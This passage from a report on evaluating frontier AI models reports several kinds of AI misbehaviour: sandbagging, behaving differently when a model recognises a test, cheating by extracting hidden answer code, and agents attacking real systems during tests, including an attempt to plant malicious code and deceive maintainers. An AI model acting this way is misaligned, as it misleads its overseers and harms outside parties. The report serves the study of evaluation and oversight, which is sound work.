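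The scale has no maximum, but a collection of tasks can only measure horizons reliably up to some limit. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To see why in a simplified example, suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the longest tasks in a collection would take a person four hours. A model with a horizon of 16 hours would solve 80% of them, and a model with a horizon of 32 hours would solve 89%. If the collection has 20 such tasks, the weaker model would solve 16 on average and the better one 17.8. That difference is about as large as the variation expected from chance, so the evaluator could easily miss a doubling of the horizon.

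METR can extend the scale by adding longer tasks, but it has to know how long people take to do them, and timing experts on tasks that last weeks is slow and expensive. The estimates also depend on scoring decisions, such as whether to count a success that the model got by cheating.

Task length is easier to interpret outside the test than a percentage score. A manager can understand that a model completes four-hour tasks half the time. But this result may not carry over to the manager's company, because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear criteria for success, and company work is often different.

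### The British government's cyber trend

The UK AI Security Institute applies the same idea to cyberattacks. It estimates the length of cyber task a model can complete on its own, measured by the time a human expert needs. The institute first estimated that this length was doubling every eight months and later revised the figure to 4.7 months. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the institute published in May 2026, the newest models were above even the faster trend.

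The revision makes a large difference to planning. A horizon that doubles every eight months grows about 2.8-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 5.9-fold. After a year, a defender who had prepared for the slower rate would have faced models with horizons about twice as long as expected. The revision also shows that a trend fitted to a few models over a year or two can change when one strong model arrives. The institute can't yet know whether the latest models are the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

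This is the closest thing a government has to NIST's series, since a public body measures successive models from competing companies on one scale. Outsiders can check much less of it because the institute doesn't publish all of its methods.

### Epoch's index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the source of the last section's figures on how often the lead changes, fits a version of the item response formula to models' scores on dozens of public and private benchmarks together. Each model gets one ability score, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores on it rise with ability. A model doesn't have to take every test, as long as enough models have taken overlapping ones. When a benchmark like FrontierMath's Tier 4 is saturated, newer and harder ones can replace it, and its results still help to place the old models.

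On this index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The index has the weaknesses of linking in general. It gives each model a single number, so a model that improves only at programming will move up in proportion to how many of the benchmarks involve programming. Contaminated and faulty benchmarks affect it too. Old scores also shift slightly when Epoch adds data and refits the formula. OpenAI's o1, for instance, has 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. By contrast, a NIST error rate for an old algorithm on a given set of photographs changes only if NIST alters the set.

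The points also have no meaning of their own. An agency can decide whether to accept one false match in 10,000, but it can't decide whether a score of 167 is safe. The index is useful for questions about pace, such as whether progress has sped up, and for showing roughly how far one model is behind another.

### Who keeps the long records

No government body appears to keep a record of frontier models as long and as public as NIST's record of face recognition. The two best-known series tracking general models over time are maintained by METR and Epoch, which are private organizations. CAISI tests models from several companies and could have built such a record, but it has stopped publishing its research. The AI Security Institute's cyber trend covers one type of danger over a short period.

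NIST's AITE program could become a record of how models compare across years, but it would have to keep some of its datasets unchanged for years and, whenever it replaces one, run the same models on the old and new sets. Keeping copies of the models, where companies allow it, would also help. NIST took the first two steps for face recognition, so it could report in 2018 that a database search that failed in 2013 would by then succeed.

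## Testing one defined task and testing open-ended capabilities

NIST could build its long record because the task stayed the same and NIST knows the true answer, or ground truth, for every pair of photographs.

Pairing photographs also multiplies the number of test items. Ten thousand photographs, each of a different person, make about 50 million pairs, and NIST knows the correct answer for each. The pairs aren't independent, because each photograph appears in 9,999 of them. Exam questions can't be paired this way, so 600 chemistry questions give only 600 results.

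### What a laboratory test can show

*An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (Phillips, Martin, Wilson and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three kinds of test. A technology evaluation compares algorithms on a fixed collection of images, so testers can repeat it exactly. A scenario evaluation tests a complete system, including its camera, on volunteers in a simulated setting. An operational evaluation measures a system in actual use, for example on the travelers passing through one airport.

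FRTE is a technology evaluation, and its error rates are a good guide to which algorithm is better, but they leave out much of what happens when the software is used. Suppose an airport kiosk's camera fails to get a usable picture of 3% of honest travelers, and its algorithm fails to match 0.2% of the rest. The kiosk will turn away about 3.2% of honest travelers, and a perfect algorithm would only lower that to 3%. In a police search, an investigator can also pick the wrong person from the candidates the software returns. The Department of Homeland Security has run scenario evaluations, called Biometric Technology Rallies, in which volunteers walk past companies' cameras.

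Operational evaluations are the most realistic, but they often lack ground truth. If a kiosk lets an impostor through, usually nobody finds out, so the airport can't count its false matches. This is a good reason to measure false matches in the laboratory, where NIST knows who is in each picture.

Laboratory tests of face recognition software closely resemble its real use, while tests of a general-purpose model usually resemble its real use much less.

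### Why general models are harder to test

No list of tasks for a general model is complete, because people find uses its developer never thought of. An evaluator can write hundreds of tests and still miss an ability that turns out to be important.

Many answers also lack a simple ground truth. A multiple-choice chemistry question has one right answer, but a plan for an experiment can be mostly sound and still fail because of one wrong step. Only an expert can judge such a plan, and expert grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another language model as the grader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government evaluators, values automated grading because it can handle many answers and treats different models consistently.

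A grader's mistakes distort the scores, however. If it gives the wrong verdict on a share $e$ of answers, a model with true accuracy $a$ will score

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e = a(1-2e)+e.$$

If the grader misgrades 10% of both correct and incorrect answers ($e$ = 10%), models with true accuracies of 40% and 60% will score 42% and 58%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. This assumes that the error rates are the same for every model. If the grader tends to mark long answers correct, a wordy model can outscore a more accurate one.

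In January 2026, NIST released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, that discusses the limits of automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* accepts that such tests can't serve every purpose, but recommends them to organizations that are short of time, expertise or money. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft treats automated benchmarks as most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less suitable for subjective or changing tasks, or when a person takes part.

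Matching faces meets all three conditions. Answering DualChem's chemistry questions probably does too, but helping a novice make a chemical weapon does not, because a person does the work and the outcome depends on that person. The draft also asks evaluators to document whether a benchmark directly measures what they care about or is only a proxy for it. A high score on written chemistry questions is at best a proxy for the danger that a model could help a novice make a weapon.

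CAISI divides its work in a similar way. It uses automated tests for software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics, according to NIST (2026), and works with other agencies on separate assessments of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities.

NIST's ARIA program has also piloted a broader kind of test, which combined model testing, red teaming (trying to make a system misbehave) and field testing (NIST, 2025). In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki, who in 2000 helped draw up the distinction between technology, scenario and operational evaluations, says that human testers can reveal effects nobody had predicted. ARIA's field tests put human users in realistic scenarios, so they are closer to scenario evaluations than operational ones.

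In ARIA's pilot, NIST combined expert annotators' judgments and testers' impressions into a single structure of scores. These scores cover more than an error rate does, but they are harder to interpret. If two systems get different combined scores, a reader has to look at the parts to find out why, and has to agree with how NIST weighted them.

### How far a benchmark score generalizes

Even when every question has a right answer, an evaluator has to decide what the score is supposed to describe. A second NIST report from early 2026, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions.

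Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions many times and always gets the same 50 right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, and more repetitions will never show any variation. But another 100 questions of the same kind might happen to include 45 or 55 that it can answer. The standard error of its generalized accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}}=0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 40% to 60%.

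A second model might have a 50% chance on every question. It would also score about 50%, but its results would change from run to run. In general, let $p_i$ be the chance that a model answers question $i$ correctly, and suppose the evaluator asks $n$ questions $K$ times each. Then the two standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}}=\sqrt{\frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{nK}},\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{generalized}}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{n}+\frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{nK}},$$

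where the bar means an average over all the questions. More runs shrink the terms that contain $K$, which come from the model's inconsistency. The term with $\text{Var}(p_i)$ comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can shrink it.

| Standard error, 100 questions | Model that always gets the same 50 right | Model with a 50% chance on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | 0 points | 5 points |
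| Benchmark accuracy, 10 runs | 0 points | 1.6 points |
| Generalized accuracy, 1 run | 5 points | 5 points |
| Generalized accuracy, 10 runs | 5 points | 1.6 points |

An evaluator who runs the test once can't tell the two models apart. NIST found a milder version of this contrast in real results. The models it studied averaged about 83% on two parts of the BIG-Bench Hard test. They mostly got the same questions right each time on word problems about small tables of data, but their answers to the same question varied more when the task was to judge whether an argument is logically valid.

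To separate the two sources of variation, NIST recommends a generalized linear mixed model. This is close to the item response formula that exam boards use, with question difficulties treated as random draws from a wider population. NIST fitted such models to 22 language models' results on three benchmarks, and in many cases the method gave narrower margins of error than the usual calculations. It also estimated how hard each question was. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, these estimates bore little relation to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. Either models struggle with different questions than people do, or the writers misjudged how hard the questions were.

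The distinction affects rankings. Two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's fixed questions but not on the wider set of similar questions, because the benchmark may happen to suit one of them. A report that one model "beat" another should therefore specify the kind of accuracy.

All of this assumes that the benchmark is a fair sample of some larger set of questions. NIST's mugshots come close, because they are a large part of what the police collect. Question writers usually produce whatever they find interesting, difficult or easy to grade, so it is often unclear what larger set their questions represent. Even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy covers only similar questions, which for DualChem are other written questions about chemistry. To learn what a person could do with the answers, evaluators have to include people in the test.

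### Measuring how much a model helps people

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers recruit volunteers, assign each of them at random to work with or without the model, and compare the results. In the simplest case,

$$\text{uplift}=P(\text{success with the model})-P(\text{success without it}).$$

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated. The result also depends on what the group without AI is allowed to use. A model may help greatly compared with working from memory but hardly at all compared with an hour on a search engine.

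Researchers don't agree on what "uplift" covers. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK institute has used the term for the help AI could give bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, with no people involved.

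*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models gave novices a large advantage on biology tasks that can be done at a computer. Novices with only the internet got about 5% of the answers right, and those who also had language models got over 17%. The paper describes the second group as 4.16 times more accurate, but this appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. On one coding task involving DNA fragments, the average score was 0.778 with a model and 0.167 without. Novices with models did no better only on long written questions about virology (0.534 against 0.582).

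The novices with models often did about as well as the models alone, or better. This suggests that much of the uplift came from passing on the models' answers, which is much easier at a keyboard than in a laboratory.

The other important study from 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describes a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, the largest public trial of its kind. Earlier laboratory studies had about ten participants or fewer, or were short. The trial's researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group, and independent judges decided whether each attempt had succeeded.

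The novices attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the core series of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

So few people completed the whole series that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on it. Even if ten people with models had finished and only five without, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The separate tasks are more informative. The group with models did better on four of the five, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the group without, a difference that just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely,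 with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their chances, but the best single guess is a modest benefit.

The two studies are consistent. Laboratory work requires knowing the right procedure, but the volunteers also needed steady hands, practice and the ability to notice when something had gone wrong. A model that answers questions well can supply the knowledge of procedure much more easily than the rest.

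The laboratory trial isn't strong evidence about the models of late 2026, because its volunteers used models from mid-2025. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, the lead among frontier models would typically have changed about three times. An evaluator who needs an answer before a release can't run a summer-long trial on every model. The trial also tested novices, while a government may worry more about a few people with some training and much more time.

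*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that, in uplift studies, a detailed description of how people work with the model is worth more than a statistical test of whether uplift occurred, because regulators don't currently need a yes-or-no answer. This is a reasonable way to find out how a model helps and where people get stuck. It is much less useful for comparing two models, because it produces no number to compare, and a government needs that comparison to know whether the danger is growing.

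NIST began to address the lack of common practice in November 2026. According to its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it published draft guidance on uplift evaluations on November 24 and will take comments until February 22. In the January announcement of the benchmark guide, CAISI had said it expected to write guidelines for further types of evaluation. A common definition would be progress, since different organizations' "uplift" figures may now measure different things.

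### A simulated network attack

The British AI Security Institute instead tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks by having it attack a simulated company network. The exercise, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. A newer version of the same model later completed it in 6 of 10.

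This test has a ground truth, because the model either takes over the network or does not. The institute also counts the steps completed, so it can compare models that never finish. In the April test, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Ten runs can show that a model is capable of the attack. If the true success rate were 1%, three successes would occur in only about one of every 9,000 sets of ten runs, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The 3 out of 10 also understates the risk, because attackers can try again. An attacker who made five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 83% of the time.

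Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With 3 successes, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and with 6 it runs from about 26% to 88%. Two versions with the same ability would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence that the newer version is better. The institute would need about 40 runs of each version to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one reliably. Failure in all ten runs wouldn't show that a model is harmless either, because a model that succeeds one time in four would fail all ten in about 6% of tests.

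Small gains in reliability can also look like large jumps in a test with so many steps. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard, and a failure at any step ends the attack. A model that completes the attack 30% of the time succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time, and one that completes it 60% of the time succeeds at each step 98.4% of the time. Cutting the failure rate at each step by a little more than half therefore doubles the rate of complete attacks.

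More runs would still test the model on only one network. In NIST's terms, ten runs of one exercise are like asking one exam question ten times, which gives a good measure of performance on that question but little information about others. The exercise also had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. It resembles a scenario evaluation, and a model that succeeds in it might fail against a well-defended company. The result also depends on the tools and computing budget testers give the model.

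### Testing one hazard at a time

Critics of the face recognition comparison object that no definitive test exists for the most important qualities of general models, such as persuasiveness or dangerous knowledge of chemistry. NIST could choose a procedure that produces a precise number, but experts might still disagree about how to measure these qualities.

Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by asking narrower questions. They may never agree on how dangerous a model is in general, but they can agree on whether it took over a simulated network or whether a novice's cells grew. To test persuasion, researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a model or read a leaflet, then count how many in each group change their minds. DualChem takes the same narrow approach to chemistry, and FedScoop describes it as a way to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in that field.

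An organization with a single use in mind may need only narrow testing. An agency that wants a model to sort permit applications can test it on old applications whose outcomes the agency knows, much like testing a face recognition algorithm. In August 2026, NIST announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework it is developing for designing tests around particular applications. AITE's three tests are also narrow, and NIST warns against expecting similar results on other data and tasks.

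The reply is weaker for offices that study dangerous capabilities. Each narrow test is easier to score than the hazard it represents, partly because the testers left out something difficult. The network attack test had no defenders, and the laboratory trial did not cover obtaining dangerous materials. A positive result on such a test is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that a real attack would succeed.

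Evaluators also have to think of a hazard before they can test for it. NIST faced a small version of this problem in 2020, when the pandemic led people to wear masks. It added digital masks to its existing photographs and soon published how much worse the algorithms did. NIST could respond quickly because the task and the ground truth had not changed. An unexpected danger from a general model may need an entirely new test, and evaluators may learn of the danger only after somebody has caused harm.

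Governments already list different hazards. The EU's list includes loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct or stop a system. CAISI does not focus on that risk, so a model that only CAISI has assessed may not have been tested for it.

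## Results that depend on the tester and the model's behavior

An office can test for the right hazard and still get a misleading result, because a frontier model's score depends on how the tester runs the model and how the model behaves during the test. NIST hardly has this problem with face recognition. A company that enters FRTE wants the lowest possible error rate. Its program must give the same output for the same input, and the tester's skill makes little difference because NIST only has to run the program.

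### How the setup changes the score

Elicitation is the work an evaluator does to bring out what a model can do. To test whether a model can find security flaws in a program, an evaluator could paste the code into a prompt and ask for a list of flaws. It could also let the model run the program, look things up and keep notes, which requires a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. The evaluator can use more computing, so that the model reasons for longer or makes more attempts, and it can train the model further on similar tasks.

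ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of ARC Prize's reasoning test, shows how much the harness can matter. The model plays simple turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of moves it needs with the number people need. OpenAI investigated after its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, a technique called compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

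OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with a test on which its model did badly, but ARC Prize itself found a large effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for keeping reasoning and shortening long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

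| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize published the best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day for the same model. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none" than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The twelve runs in the table cost nearly $360,000 at the prices ARC Prize lists.

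Both scores are useful. A buyer comparing models from several companies needs one harness for all of them, which is why ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness. An office that wants to know what an attacker could do with a model should look at the higher score, because an attacker will use whichever harness works best. It is a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet made this mistake too. With the same harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

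A test of a frontier model therefore gives a lower bound on its ability, provided that the model's successes are genuine, because someone with a better harness may later get more out of it. FRTE avoids this problem because companies submit finished programs with the settings they think best. Evaluators of frontier models can also ask the company for help. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness. But a company will give its best advice only if it wants a high score.

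### When a low score helps the company

In a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score can save a company money and time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, so OpenAI added safeguards, which cost money and can block honest customers. A company also avoids the 30 days of government access that the June 2026 executive order allows if its model falls short of the US government's cyber standard.

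Deliberate underperformance on a capability test is called sandbagging. A company could sandbag by giving evaluators a weaker version of the model, recommending a poor harness or training the model to do badly on certain questions. It would struggle to hide programming ability this way, because its customers want that ability and would notice if it were missing. Knowledge of chemical weapons would be easier to hide, since hardly any customers ask for it and filters block most questions about it.

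A model could also sandbag without its developer's knowledge, if it recognized the test and worked out that a high score would lead to restrictions. This is probably the smaller worry for current models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR there is strong evidence that today's models don't game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals.

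The evaluator sees the same low score whether the company is hiding an ability, the model is hiding it, or the ability doesn't exist. Further training can help tell these cases apart, because a model that already has the knowledge should need much less training to show it than a model that has to learn it.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognized an emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Volkswagen did this on purpose, but a language model can learn to spot tests without its developer intending it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) lists the clues OpenAI has identified as made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed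 to provoke a certain reaction. Each generation of models notices more of these clues.

Models' awareness of being tested has already disrupted some safety tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that this awareness has influenced the results of tests of whether models behave as intended. The two work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates models for deceptive behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's behavior because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

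Anthropic looks for signs that a model is aware of being tested, both in its internal activity and in what it writes. In its automated audits, an investigator examines the internal activity, and a judge scores how far awareness of the test shaped a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts in the audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. It criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

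One experiment suggests that models can look better when they are told they are being tested. In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

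Anthropic ran the other experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. Ivanov quotes its finding that suppressing an internal signal associated with being tested moderately increased misaligned behavior. The resulting rate was higher than Claude Opus 4.5's normal rate but lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

In an OpenAI study from November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations from anonymized Codex records. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the Codex cases.

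This is probably because many of them misread the purpose of the test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. According to Infobae, the researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

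Other research finds little effect in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two such studies. In a 2025 study of 25 models, compliance with requests changed by more than 1% in only five. In a 2026 study, models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. The paper also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests.

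The evidence so far is mixed on whether evaluators are losing the ability to test models in situations where the models think nobody is watching, as Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written. But an evaluator can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a fixed amount from its score, because the error can go in either direction. The problem is worse for tests of what a model would choose to do than for tests of what it can do, and CAISI mostly runs capability tests.

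### Cheating

Cheating can also make a model's score too high. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task within its rules. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its usual harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's estimate of the model's time horizon therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating.

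| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 10 hours. It solves six honestly, fails six and cheats on eight. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. In the time-horizon formula with $\beta = 1$, these rates give horizons of 4.3, 10 and 23 hours.

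None of the three ways of scoring cheating attempts is right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR trusted none of the figures. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

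The British institute has also found cheating in its cyber tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system without leaving the task's scope. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not the target. The institute saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated.

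Cheating rates depend on the tester. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time on the benchmark that peralice helps to develop. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports a rate of 11% on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan got 4.1%. These figures don't conflict, because the tests contain different tasks with different temptations, but none of them shows how often the model cheats in general. On both CheatBench and Gray Swan's test, some competitors had much higher rates, such as Grok's 78% on CheatBench.

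### Tests that reach real systems

In 2026, models under test also acted on real systems outside the test. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

Later that month it happened to a government evaluator, UK AISI, which was running a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real harm.

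UK AISI had given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape, and had switched off the companies' cyber filters. It did both to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. The activity began on July 25, and the institute noticed it on July 28 through general security monitoring, because it had no system for watching the exercise as it ran. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

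UK AISI and Anthropic then investigated separately. When Anthropic replayed the exercise from a certain point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). When the institute repeated the exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. Otherwise, a model's mistaken belief that it is in a test could excuse almost anything it does.

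On October 16, 2026, NIST (through CAISI), NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance on control incidents. The guidance sets out ten practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator has set.

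Much of the guidance concerns containment. According to the National Law Review, the agencies want operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Operators should use each machine only once, let agents reach only approved network addresses, and monitor the model, the harness, the computer and the network. They should assess the risks before starting and keep enough records to reconstruct what each agent did. After an incident, they should confirm that the controls work before restarting, tell the people affected, and voluntarily report the incident to CAISI and the NSA.

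*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a security company executive, argues that the guidance is written for the laboratories and neglects the organizations that the agents reach. It counts roughly 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party.

These practices add staff, computers and time to every government test of a capable agent. NIST can run a face recognition program offline, and the program only processes photographs, so nobody has to watch it. An office testing cyber agents has to build a separate environment, test its defenses and keep people ready to shut it down. The office can reuse much of this equipment, and one risk assessment can cover several runs. But somebody still has to check each new model's behavior, often within the few days evaluators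 get before a release.

Containment can also lower the score. A real attacker can use the whole internet, so a model that can reach only a short list of addresses may look less dangerous than it is. UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is building finer network controls to keep the exercises realistic. It could also put copies of useful websites inside the test network, but a model may notice that they are copies.

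### What evaluators can do

Evaluators can publish their elicitation protocol, meaning the harness, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and any extra training. ARC Prize does much of this by publishing its testing software and labeling the results from each harness. NPR reports that some evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a disclosure standard that includes questions about testing conditions. A published protocol lets readers see whether two scores are comparable, but it doesn't make the elicitation good. Publishing a harness that makes a model better at hacking would also help criminals. A government office could publish a standard harness for comparing models and keep its strongest one private.

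Reading transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, is the best defense against cheating. UK AISI reviews them by hand for every capability result it publishes, and uses a language model to flag suspicious runs. But models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and when the institute asked them about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute also did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

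The volume of transcripts is another difficulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. Using Claude to check Claude is a weakness, and the October guidance recommends cross-checking with models from a different family.

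A second evaluator can repeat the test with its own harness and staff. If each evaluator has a 70% chance of bringing out a dangerous capability and their chances are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. Evaluators share methods, so the actual gain is smaller. The higher of two genuine scores is the better estimate of a dangerous capability, because each score is a lower bound on what the model can do. The AI Security Institute and CAISI have jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models.

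Repeating a test won't help if the model recognizes both versions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models can recognize a given test as a test. Evaluators can use it to check their own tests before running them, but they would have to check again for each new generation of models. Comparing a test with real use, as OpenAI did with its Codex records, is more direct, but a government office would have to get those records from the company.

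## Publishing results without a pass mark

After an office gets a test result it trusts, it must decide whether to publish it and whether the result should have consequences. For face recognition, NIST publishes every result and leaves the consequences to others. US testing of frontier models has moved in the opposite direction since June 2026. The government has forced a company to withdraw two models and then approved their return, while publishing little about how it makes these decisions.

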